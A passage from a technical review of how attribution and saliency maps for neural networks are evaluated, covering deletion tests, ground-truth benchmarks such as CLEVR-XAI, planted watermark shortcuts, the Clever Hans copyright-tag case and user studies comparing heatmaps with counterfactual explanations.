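In a video game, a researcher can change an object and have the game draw the new image, which leaves no deleted pixels to fill in. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2020), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, used this method to test claims that others had based on saliency maps of programs trained to play Atari games. In Breakout, a player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks and can score many points by opening a tunnel through it. Saliency maps had highlighted the tunnel, which suggested that the program had learned to aim for it. Atrey and colleagues reflected the wall so that the tunnel appeared on the other side. If the program responded to tunnels wherever they were, the highlighting around the tunnel should have been mirrored too, but it was not.

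In a second game, Amidar, the maps highlighted the displayed score. Changing the displayed number made the program play worse, but different changes harmed its play to different degrees while the maps stayed similar. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but don't confirm them.

Their experiments go further than a deletion test by testing what people infer from a map. The claim that the program aims for tunnels would have been wrong even if the tunnel's pixels had affected its next move exactly as the map indicated. The experiments cover a few games and three kinds of map, so they do not show how often such inferences are wrong.

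### How the test changes the ranking

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) compared four ways of deleting patches on a single network, a vision transformer that classified breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They set patches to black, to white or to the darkest value in the scan, or used attention masking, which excludes a patch from the transformer's computation. The black and white values lay outside the range of the test scans. The table gives deletion areas for some of the attribution methods, where lower is better. Gradient attention rollout combines attention weights across layers with gradients, while Grad-SAM and HiResCAM are related to Grad-CAM.

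| Method | Black | Darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, no method clearly beat a random order. All the areas were close to one third, which is the average confidence of a three-class network that ignores the image. The black patches therefore probably disrupted the network wherever they were placed. With attention masking, the same maps did far better than random, so someone who had tried only black patches would have wrongly concluded that none of the methods worked.

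Poolpol and colleagues also emphasise that the best method depends on the test. For example, gradient attention rollout did best over the first 30% of deletions, and Grad-CAM did best on insertion. These differences are small, and the two methods' 95% confidence intervals overlap in every case, so they are weaker evidence than the failure of the black patches.

The choice of class made a larger difference. Grad-CAM explains one class, whereas plain attention weights are the same for all classes. To compare them fairly, Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes. This raised its deletion area under attention masking from 0.336 to 0.475, worse than the 0.407 for the last layer's attention weights. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage therefore came from information about the class. The study used one network with an accuracy of only 57%, and the methods may rank differently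 elsewhere.

The size of the deleted patches can matter as well, because a small patch may cover only one of several redundant pixels.

Rankings also differ between fields. Integrated gradients did badly in the retraining tests on small photographs, but in *Position* (2026), which examines models that process DNA, it had the smallest deletion areas for most of the DNA-binding proteins. Its results varied a good deal, and no method was consistently best.

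### Deletion tests on transformers

For language models, researchers delete words or sentences. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, replaced the sentences of a prompt with end-of-sequence tokens, starting with the highest-scoring, and measured how likely the model still was to give its original answer. Their method, CAGE, takes existing scores and adds each prompt sentence's influence through text the model generated earlier. It reduced the deletion area in all 80 comparisons in their main results, by an average of 11% on two datasets and 16% on a third.

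The kind of edit used in the deletion test may favour some attribution methods. On arithmetic problems with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, integrated gradients had a deletion area of 0.429, while a method that scores each sentence by replacing it with end-of-sequence tokens had a deletion area of 0.285 (lower is better). The second method's better score is unsurprising because it makes the same edit as the test.

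Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, tested LRP on transformers that identify a cell's type from the activity of its genes. As You and colleagues did with film reviews, they removed features in both orders, most relevant first and least relevant first, and measured the gap between the two curves. This should cancel some of the effect of unnatural inputs, which both orders produce. Higher values are better, but are comparable only within a row because the models' outputs have different scales. The AH rule, like CP-LRP, treats attention weights as constants.

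| Model | LRP, AH rule | LRP, AttnLRP rule | Integrated gradients | Gradient times input | Attention rollout | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell2Sentence, Pythia-410M | 1.198 | 1.283 | 1.160 | −0.600 | 0.017 | 0.013 |
| Cell2Sentence, Gemma2-2B | 1.085 | 0.945 | 0.068 | −0.121 | −0.002 | 0.005 |
| scGPT, blood cells | 4.948 | 5.140 | −1.576 | 0.268 | 0.885 | −0.008 |

LRP did best on all three models, though integrated gradients came close on the first. A negative value means that removing the supposedly least relevant genes did more harm than removing the most relevant ones. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used this test to choose LRP's rules for each model, which would tend to favor the method. That probably doesn't explain the whole result, because both versions of LRP in the table did better than every other method on every model.

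They ran a more demanding check on another model, which predicts how cells respond when an experimenter alters a gene. The model receives the identity of the altered gene as a separate input. When they removed this input, the changes in the output had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the relevance LRP had assigned to it. This comes closer to the agreement condition than a deletion curve does, because it compares the scores with the sizes of observed effects, although a rank correlation does not test the scale of the scores.

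## Correctness: tests with a known answer

Deletion tests score a map by how a network responds to damaged images. Researchers can avoid damaging images by building datasets in which they know which pixels a correct map should mark. But they have used three standards of correctness, and a map can meet one and fail another.

### What counts as the right answer

A test may require a map to mark the pixels that carry information about the label, the pixels the network uses, or the region a person would mark. These standards differ when we add two pixels to the glare example. The network still computes f = x₁ − x₂ and ignores the new pixels.

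| Pixel | Carries label information | Network uses it | A person would mark it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Object with glare over it | yes | yes | yes |
| 2. Glare alone | no | yes | no |
| 3. Watermark that appears mostly with one label | yes | no | no |
| 4. Part of the object that always looks the same | no | no | yes |

If the first two pixels have the values 4 and 3, the decomposition is (4, −3, 0, 0). It marks exactly the pixels the network uses. It wrongly includes the glare if read as a guide to label information or as an outline of the object, and it misses the watermark in the first case and the unchanging part of the object in the second. No map can match all three columns, because they list different pixels.

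### Questions about computer-generated scenes

In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) wanted images whose background could not help the network, so they used CLEVR. In this task, a network answers questions about computer-generated scenes, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" Each of their 10,000 images shows 3 to 10 simple objects on a plain grey surface. The software that draws the scenes can also output each object's exact pixels, which serve as the mask. The dataset has 39,761 simple questions about one object and 100,000 complex ones, which may involve counting or comparing objects. The network answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly.

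Arras and colleagues scored the maps in two ways. Mass accuracy is the share of the map's total score that lies inside the mask. Rank accuracy is the share of the k highest-scoring pixels that lie inside the mask, where k is the number of pixels in the mask. For a map with scores (6, 2, 1, 1) and a mask containing the first and third pixels, mass accuracy is 7/10 and rank accuracy is 1/2. Both measures need maps without negative values, so they combined each pixel's three colour scores into one non-negative number.

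The table shows average results for simple questions that the network answered correctly. "LRP" here means the z⁺ rule in every layer except the first, which uses the zᴮ rule.

| Method | Target object: mass accuracy | Target object: rank accuracy | All objects: mass accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
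| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

Integrated gradients put 97% of its score on objects but only 71% on the target object. The 97% is partly due to the baseline. The best baseline was the average colour of the images, a grey close to the background, which gives background pixels scores near zero whatever the network computes. With a black baseline, mass accuracy on the target object was only 0.27.

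For complex questions, more than one mask can be justified. LRP's mass accuracy was 0.82 when the mask contained only the objects that the question singles out, and 0.91 when it contained every object selected at any step in reaching the answer.

Arras and colleagues tuned each method's settings on this benchmark to compare the methods at their best. Users have no masks for tuning on their own images, so they may get worse results. For example, SmoothGrad's mass accuracy would have been at least 0.10 lower with the noise level and number of samples its developers recommend.

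This ranking contradicts earlier tests. Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test but came last here, while guided backpropagation failed that test and did fairly well here. Arras and colleagues suspect that the earlier tests are at fault, because they altered the network or its data and CLEVR-XAI changes neither. Grad-CAM's coarse grid probably also lowered its score, since its rank accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.55 when the target object was large.

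The masks rest on the assumption that the network relies on the target object. To check this, Arras and colleagues looked separately at questions about colour, which can be answered only from the target. The results hardly changed, so they concluded that the network focuses on the target. This reasoning is partly circular, because their evidence for where the network looks comes from the maps under test. To find the tiny cyan sphere, a network may also need to compare it with other objects, in which case some score on those objects would be correct. Arras and colleagues also mention that shadows, which the masks leave out, could help the network recognise shapes.

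### A different answer with the same map

LRP did best here with the z⁺ rule. According to Sixt and colleagues, z⁺ maps hardly depend on a network's later layers. Arras and colleagues suggested that this problem might become serious only in networks much deeper than their 12-layer one. Sixt and Landgraf trained the same kind of network and computed 1,000 z⁺ maps for the correct answer. They compared these with maps for a wrong answer of the same type, such as "cube" instead of "sphere", and with maps for a different question. The highlighting moved to other parts of the image when they changed the question, but the maps looked the same when they changed the answer.

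Both results follow from the network's design. It pairs positions from an 8-by-8 grid of image features and attaches the encoded question to every pair before the fully connected layers. Training fits the image features and the encoded question to each other, so positions that match the question produce stronger activations, which the z⁺ rule picks up. The later layers, which choose between "sphere" and "cube", have almost no influence on the map. Sixt and Landgraf point out that retraining these layers for a new task would leave the map unchanged, so the map could not explain the new network.

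Some similarity between the two maps is reasonable, because the evidence for both answers lies on the same object. But a map that divides up the score for "sphere" should differ somewhere from one for "cube". High mass accuracy is therefore good evidence that a map highlights the right object, but weak evidence that it explains the answer.

### Planted features

Researchers can be more certain of what a network uses if they plant the only useful feature themselves. Suppose they label photographs at random and then add a small mark to every photograph with one of the labels. Nothing else in the photographs predicts the label, so a network that beats chance on new photographs must use the mark.

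In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) modified datasets to create known answers of this kind. They tested saliency maps, attention weights and rationales (passages that a text model selects as the basis for its decision). They found several deficiencies in these methods and recommend that developers test new methods against a known answer before deploying them.

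Other benchmarks use artificial objects. Arras and colleagues describe one with synthetic flowers, in which features such as the colour of the petals or the stem determine the class. FunnyBirds (2023) consists of computer-generated birds. Researchers can measure how much a network relied on a part, such as the beak, by redrawing the bird without it, which leaves no hole in the image.

However, these networks solve artificial tasks, and a map's accuracy on them may not carry over to real tasks. An artificial mark may also be much more conspicuous than a faint shadow in a medical scan. A method that highlighted whatever stands out would then do well on the benchmark but poorly on real scans.

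### Watermarks on cats and dogs

*Feature salience* tested whether attribution methods do highlight whatever stands out. Its main experiment used 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs and a translucent, light-coloured watermark. There were three training conditions:

- Informative: the watermark was on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats.
- Uninformative: it was on half of the images in each class.
- Absent: no training image had a watermark.

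For each condition, the researchers trained small convolutional networks on five splits of the data, with five random starts per split. They measured performance by AUROC, here the probability that a random dog image gets a higher "dog" score than a random cat image. Networks trained with the informative watermark scored 0.92, but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes, so they had learned to rely on it. Networks trained with the uninformative watermark scored 0.89 on both kinds of test data.

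If maps show what a network has learned, the watermark should score much higher for the networks that relied on it. The study measured the watermark's relative importance, which is the average absolute score of its pixels divided by the average over the whole image. A value of 1 means the map gives the watermark no extra emphasis. The table shows the results for test images of cats with and without the watermark. Gradient SHAP approximates Shapley values using gradients, and the Laplace filter detects edges without using any network.

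| Method | Informative: with / without | Uninformative: with / without | Absent: with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 / 1.06 | 1.36 / 1.08 | 1.82 / 1.24 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 / 1.11 | 1.72 / 1.03 | 2.44 / 1.17 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 / 1.10 | 1.70 / 1.03 | 2.38 / 1.16 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 / 1.17 | 1.76 / 1.08 | 2.32 / 1.19 |
| LRP-αβ, α = 2 | 2.11 / 1.01 | 1.77 / 0.99 | 3.18 / 1.13 |
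| Laplace filter | 1.79 / 1.07 | 1.79 / 1.07 | 1.79 / 1.07 |

Every method emphasised the watermark in every condition, and most strongly for networks trained without watermarks. Across all three conditions, the presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45–67% of the variation in relative importance, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative in training explained only 2–3%, although the difference was in the expected direction for every method.

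The researchers also reversed the colour encoding so that bright pixels had low values. The pictures and the networks' performance stayed essentially the same, but integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now generally gave the watermark less importance than the same area without it. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still emphasised the watermark. In a second experiment, with 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, the researchers changed the lightness of whole images. Every method except deconvolution gave lightness more importance in lightened images and less in darkened ones, whether or not lightness had been informative in training.

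*Feature salience* concludes that the scores depend mainly on the test image and are largely independent of the network, but the results don't fully support this. The study had no control with untrained networks. Its closest substitutes were the edge filter, the raw image and the networks trained without watermarks, but those networks did respond to the watermark. Their AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half of the test images in each class had one, so a high score for the watermark may correctly reflect its effect on the output. Taking absolute values also hides whether the watermark counted as evidence for "dog", which is where the training conditions should differ most. Finally, reversing the colours had the effect one would expect from the zero-baseline problem, since the methods' default settings multiply by pixel values or something close to them.

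Despite these objections, someone who sees a highlighted watermark still cannot conclude that the network has learned a shortcut, because networks that had not learned the shortcut produced similar maps. Testing the networks on data in which the watermark was no longer informative did reveal the difference.

### Whether to mark a suppressor

Networks trained with the uninformative watermark may have used its pixels to subtract it from the image of the animal underneath. That would make the watermark a suppressor, and researchers disagree about whether a correct map should mark it.

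Wilming, Haufe and colleagues say that suppressors should not count as important, because they require an important feature to have a statistical association with the label. They argue that people use maps to find shortcuts, discover what drives a disease or decide what to change, and that a suppressor would mislead them in each case. *Feature salience* adds that "correcting" a network that merely removes the watermark would be unnecessary and might make it less accurate. It also cites several synthetic benchmarks, including the non-linear image problems of XAI-TRIS, in which popular methods marked features outside the ground truth. Deletion tests can't settle the dispute, since they reward a method for marking suppressors.

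The opposing argument is that a map should describe the network. Blackening the glare pixel in the file raises the output from 1 to 4, and a map that scores this pixel 0 would hide that effect. An engineer who wants to know what happens if a sensor fails needs to see the suppressor. Janzing and colleagues argue for interventional Shapley values on similar grounds.

The objection to marking a suppressor is strongest when heatmaps are read, as they commonly are, as a guide to where the evidence for the label lies. But if correctness in general required marked features to be associated with the label, the correct map for one network and one image could, oddly, change with the data even if the network's computation stayed the same.

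PatternAttribution, the method that Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues proposed in 2017, accepts this consequence and tries to repair LRP accordingly. Sixt and Landgraf describe it as a way to learn the root points from data. For a linear model, it estimates how each pixel varies with the output:

aᵢ = Cov(xᵢ, f) / Var(f), scoreᵢ = wᵢaᵢf.

If the label and the glare are independent, a = (1, 0), and the image (4, 3) receives the scores (1, 0), as in the first section. The root point is (4, 3) − (1, 0) = (3, 3), which shows the same glare without the object. If glare is instead more common with high labels, so that their covariance is 0.5, and the label's variance is 1, then a = (1.5, 0.5), and the same image and weights give the scores (1.5, −0.5).

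In the simple case, this meets the standard that Wilming, Haufe and colleagues set, but the map no longer shows the effect of editing the glare pixel. In deep networks, PatternAttribution is also insensitive to class, as Sixt and colleagues found. Another option is to report the two facts separately. *Feature salience* describes an approach that combines a trained model with a statistical test of each feature by itself. A feature that the model uses but that isn't associated with the label would then count as a possible suppressor. This should work better for features with fixed meanings, such as age or blood pressure, than for pixels, because an object can appear anywhere in a photograph.

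### Outlines and thresholds

For medical images, the usual standard is a region that an expert marks. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Aksoy, 2025) cites a 2024 study of mammograms in which the best methods highlighted the diagnostically relevant regions with 41% accuracy. In 2022, Saporta and co-authors compared maps with radiologists' markings on chest X-rays and also found limitations. Poor agreement does not show whether the map or the network is at fault, because a correct map should mark the wrong region if the network relies on it.

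To compare a map with an outline, researchers often keep only the map's pixels above a threshold and compute the intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. Which map scores higher can depend on the threshold. Suppose the correct region is the first two of four pixels, and two maps give the scores (1, 0.6, 0.4, 0) and (1, 0.8, 0.8, 0). At a threshold of 0.5, the first map has an IoU of 1 and the second 2/3. At 0.7, the first map keeps only one pixel and its IoU drops to 1/2, while the second stays at 2/3.

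Aksoy measured this effect on 500 photographs of skin lesions, using a network that distinguished melanoma from other lesions. The area in the last column combines 19 thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95. XRAI scores whole regions using integrated gradients.

| Method | IoU at 0.3 | IoU at 0.5 | IoU at 0.7 | Area under the IoU curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.278 | 0.233 | 0.148 | 0.184 |
| LIME | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.141 |
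| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.198 | 0.110 | 0.054 | 0.117 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.186 | 0.127 | 0.067 | 0.115 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.090 | 0.042 | 0.020 | 0.061 |

Among the seven methods in the study, LIME ranked fourth at a threshold of 0.3, second at 0.5 and first at 0.7. Its maps give each segment of the image a single score, and its IoU stayed the same at all three thresholds while the other methods' regions shrank. Aksoy summarizes the threshold's effect on rankings as more than 200 percentage points, but that figure is how far one method's IoU moved relative to its area under the curve. That method, plain integrated gradients, came last at all three thresholds, so its rank did not change.

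Aksoy recommends the area under the curve because it avoids choosing one threshold. However, the area gives every threshold equal weight, which is also a choice, and it depends on how the software rescales each map to run from 0 to 1. A single extreme pixel can cause the rescaling to push all the others below most thresholds.

The area also means little without a simple comparison. Each of the 207 lesions that Aksoy classed as large covered at least 14% of the image, so a map that marked the entire image would have an area of about 0.13 or more for every one. On these lesions, plain integrated gradients averaged 0.087 and XRAI averaged 0.254.

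## Usefulness: what people can do with each kind of explanation

A map can mark the right pixels on a benchmark and still not help the person who looks at it. Studies of usefulness therefore measure how well people do a task with an explanation. Common tasks are predicting what a network will answer, judging whether its answer is correct, and finding a cue it should not use, such as a watermark.

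People's satisfaction with an explanation, or their trust in the model, does not show that the explanation is useful. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) warns that a striking picture can make people feel they understand a network whether or not the picture is accurate. Asking people if they would deploy a model is not much more reliable. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) reports that participants in pilot studies called a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased.

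### The copyright tag

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, describe the best-known case in which maps exposed an unwanted cue. They compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that summarises small patches of an image statistically before classifying it. On PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes, both recognised horses very accurately. The LRP maps for the neural network highlighted the horse and rider, but those for the Fisher vector classifier highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a copyright tag naming the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag.

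The maps only suggested that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag to recognize horses, so Lapuschkin and colleagues tested this by editing photographs. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" decision but hardly affected the neural network's. Pasting a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". Off-manifold inputs are less of a concern here than in most deletion tests because most horse photographs have no tag.

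Reading thousands of maps by eye is impractical, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar maps. It computes an LRP map for every image of a class, then applies spectral clustering, which uses the eigenvalues of a matrix of similarities between the maps. A large gap between successive eigenvalues suggests that the maps fall into distinct groups. For the class "horse", the groups corresponded to horses with riders, tags in upright photographs, tags in wide photographs, and hurdles and other riding equipment.

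The clustering also revealed a flaw in the neural network that the researchers had missed when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand. The network needed square images, so the software padded the borders, and the network had learned to use this padding, which was mostly plain blue for aeroplanes. An intervention again confirmed the suspicion, since changing the padding method strongly affected the output.

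Maps from a program that played the Atari game Pinball showed almost no relevance on the flippers. The researchers then looked at the games and found that the program scored by nudging the table. They also interpreted maps from Breakout as evidence that a program had learned to dig tunnels. That interpretation needs more caution because a reflected tunnel did not attract the expected highlighting in the experiment described earlier, although that experiment used other kinds of map.

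### Cues that nobody suspects

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied how often people would find an unexpected cue, which the horse case does not show. They deliberately biased networks trained on X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of ten dog breeds by adding a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They then added the cue to images that the network had assigned to other classes, and counted the network as biased if more than 85% of these switched to the cue's class. For a normal network, fewer than 10% could switch for each cue.

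The test covered four attribution methods, but not LRP. The table shows the structural similarity (SSIM) between each method's maps for the hand X-rays and a map that marks only the cue. SSIM should be high for a biased network and low for a normal one.

| Method | Tag, biased network | Tag, normal network | Blur, biased network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
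| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.13 |

All four methods marked the tag when the network used it, but they also marked it when the network did not, so a highlighted tag could easily be a false alarm. They hardly marked the blur. (The paper's appendix also gives values of 0.49 to 0.92 for blur, under a different name for what seems to be the same measure, so the size of this failure is uncertain.)

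Adebayo and colleagues also considered a user who has only images without the cue. For such hand X-rays, guided backpropagation's maps for the tag-biased network had a similarity of 0.75 to those for the normal network, so they would give the user little warning. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the other methods' maps would not reveal the problem either, although their similarity was only 0.35–0.39. These low values don't prove that conclusion, but it is plausible. Noisy maps from two separately trained networks can differ for many reasons, and a user would not know from the difference to look for a tag.

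Their user study is more direct evidence. Its 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. Only one randomly chosen group knew that the classifier might rely on a spurious cue. With SmoothGrad maps, the median rating in both groups was 4 for the normal network and 3 for the biased one. Participants who saw only predictions gave the biased network a median rating of 4, so the maps may have made people more hesitant, but they did not lead them to reject the network. The only group with a median below 3 knew about the possible cue and used a method that scores concepts named in advance.

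These results are compatible with the horse case. According to Adebayo and colleagues, a map can confirm a visible cue if the user picks an image that contains the cue and explains the model's output for the class associated with it. The horse maps met both conditions. Clustering maps from a whole collection makes finding such an image more likely, but it cannot help with a cue that the maps don't mark. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may even reveal cues that are unknown in advance, but it rates explanations with a score, which does not show whether a person would notice the cue.

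### Predicting the network's answer

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested whether heatmaps help people learn how a network decides. Participants studied images with the network's answers and, in most groups, a heatmap for each image. They then predicted the network's answers for new images without seeing any heatmaps. Hiding the heatmaps matters because one could reveal the answer without helping participants learn the rule behind it.

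The study recruited 1,150 people online for three tasks, with about 30 in each group after exclusions. In one task, a network distinguished huskies from wolves using backgrounds such as snow. Another used leaves that non-experts find hard to classify. The last used ImageNet photographs, half of which the network had misclassified. The table shows utility, which is the accuracy of people who trained with maps divided by the accuracy of people who trained without them. The control map marks conspicuous parts of the image without using the network.

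| Map shown during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Grad-CAM raised average accuracy on huskies and wolves from 62% to 82%. Heatmaps suit this task because people mainly need to learn which part of the image the network uses. On the ImageNet photographs, no method helped, and Grad-CAM had the lowest utility. Colin and colleagues also found that none of the faithfulness measures they examined predicted which maps would be useful. The maps' visual complexity better predicted when they would fail.

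Earlier studies had similarly modest results. Leavitt and Morcos describe one in which maps did not improve people's predictions about a network that answered questions about images. They describe another in which the maps helped only weakly with new images. That second study used LRP, according to Adebayo and colleagues.

### Spotting errors

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay participants to accept or reject a classifier's label for a photograph. Everyone saw the label and the classifier's confidence. Some also saw a Grad-CAM map, an extremal-perturbation map, or a map of the most conspicuous object made without using the classifier. Another group saw the three most similar training images from the predicted class.

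On ImageNet, participants who saw only the confidence score were right 72.4% of the time. Grad-CAM hardly changed this (72.6%), extremal perturbations raised it to 73.9%, and the similar images raised it to 76.1%. On dog breeds, the confidence score alone did best (61.7%), followed by Grad-CAM (60.6%), the similar images (57.2%) and extremal perturbations (56.7%). Few lay participants know enough about dogs to catch a wrong breed, and a heatmap that marks the dog's body does not help them.

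These figures come from images chosen to be hard. Two thirds of the labels were wrong, half of them because of adversarial changes to the image. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also weighted the results for unaltered images by how often each kind of case occurs in practice. On ImageNet, accepting every label above a fixed confidence was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw the confidence score were right 84.8% of the time, and people who also saw heatmaps were right up to 88.8% of the time. But the heatmap that did not depend on the classifier improved accuracy by about as much, so the gain may not have come mainly from explaining the network.

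Overlap between a map and the object's bounding box barely predicted whether people decided correctly, with correlations between −0.12 and 0.22. The study also tested 11 machine learning researchers. The six who saw similar images averaged 76.7% accuracy, and the five who saw Grad-CAM maps averaged 68.0%. This difference is suggestive, but 11 people are far too few to confirm it.

### Counterfactual X-rays against heatmaps

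*GANterfactual* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2022) compared counterfactual images with LRP and LIME. The classifier detected pneumonia in chest X-rays, where the main sign is a cloudy patch in the lung. The study analysed data from 118 participants, only eight of whom had experience in health care. For each of 12 X-rays, participants used a slider to blend the original into either its counterfactual or a heatmap, and then predicted the classifier's answer.

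The counterfactual group predicted much better than the LRP and LIME groups, with effect sizes (differences between group averages, in standard deviations) of 1.47 against LRP and 1.55 against LIME. It was also more satisfied (effect sizes of 0.70 and 0.64, in the same order) and more often named cloudiness as the deciding feature (0.85 and 0.66). The LIME group predicted poorly, but its trust was not significantly lower than the counterfactual group's. The p-value was 0.07, so there may still be a real difference in trust.

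The gap in prediction probably overstates the gap in understanding, because participants could see the explanation while they predicted. If the lung cleared as the slider moved, they could infer that the counterfactual was a healthy version and that the classifier's answer was therefore "pneumonia". Heatmaps don't give this clue, since they mark much the same places in healthy and diseased lungs. The better descriptions of cloudiness are stronger evidence that participants learned something about the classifier.

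The version of LRP in the study was also poorly suited to the task. It used the equivalent of the z⁺ rule in the convolutional layers, and earlier tests found that this rule reveals little about the class. The researchers also hid negative scores because these had confused people in a pilot study. Every group received explanations, so it is unclear whether the heatmaps helped a little, had no effect or did harm. Mertes and colleagues expect the advantage to be greatest where texture matters more than location.

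*The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023) tested only two radiologists, who rated their confidence in 240 predictions, once with attribution maps and once with an animated counterfactual. The counterfactuals raised their confidence when the network had correctly predicted a finding, but had no significant effect when it had predicted one wrongly. The added confidence in correct findings is useful, but the counterfactuals would also have to lower confidence in wrong ones to help radiologists catch errors.

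### Plain example images

Sixt and colleagues showed one group of participants counterfactuals, a second group a much simpler grid of 50 images sorted by the network's output, and a third group automatically discovered "concepts", presented as highlighted regions in example images. Their dataset shows two kinds of abstract animal made of blocks, which differ in the position of their legs. In the training data, colour and block shape were also associated with the kind of animal. Participants judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the network. After exclusions, 192 of 240 participants remained. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

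| Explanation | Overall | Legs | Colour | Shape | Background | Posture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals | 84.5 | 100.0 | 82.3 | 90.3 | 79.0 | 71.0 |
| Sorted images | 80.8 | 85.9 | 59.2 | 93.0 | 95.8 | 70.4 |
| Concepts | 32.2 | 45.8 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 18.6 | 32.2 |

The overall difference between counterfactuals and sorted images was not significant. Counterfactuals made it easier to discover the colour bias but led more people to call the background relevant. The edits changed the background very slightly, and some participants took this as a sign that it mattered. Participants who were shown concepts scored below the 50% expected from guessing.

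The answer key is less clear-cut than these percentages suggest. Changing the block shape alone flipped 3.9% of the network's answers, and bending the animal flipped 3.6%. The study counts shape as relevant and posture as irrelevant because only shape moved the output in a fairly consistent direction. A participant who called posture relevant had still noticed a real effect.

The study did not test attribution maps. A heatmap could not separate colour from shape in its images, because both occupy the same pixels. Participants had similar difficulty telling whether a highlighted animal referred to its colour, shape or rotation.

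### Short sessions with lay participants

Most of these participants were lay people who worked online for a short time, about five to eight minutes in the study by Colin and colleagues. By contrast, the researchers who found the copyright tag had helped to develop LRP and could follow up a suspicion with new experiments. The user studies are therefore weak evidence of what an engineer could learn over several weeks with a familiar network. They also don't show whether radiologists would benefit as much from counterfactual X-rays as lay participants did. The method used by Mertes and colleagues changes each image until the classifier gives the opposite answer with high confidence, and they suspect that experts would find the edits exaggerated for this reason.

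All the new experiments here used images, and the two direct comparisons between counterfactuals and attribution maps used chest X-rays. None tested the diffusion-based editors described earlier, which may avoid some unintended background changes. A fair test of those editors would include a group shown sorted or similar example images, which take little work to produce, and would hide the explanations while participants predict the network's answers.
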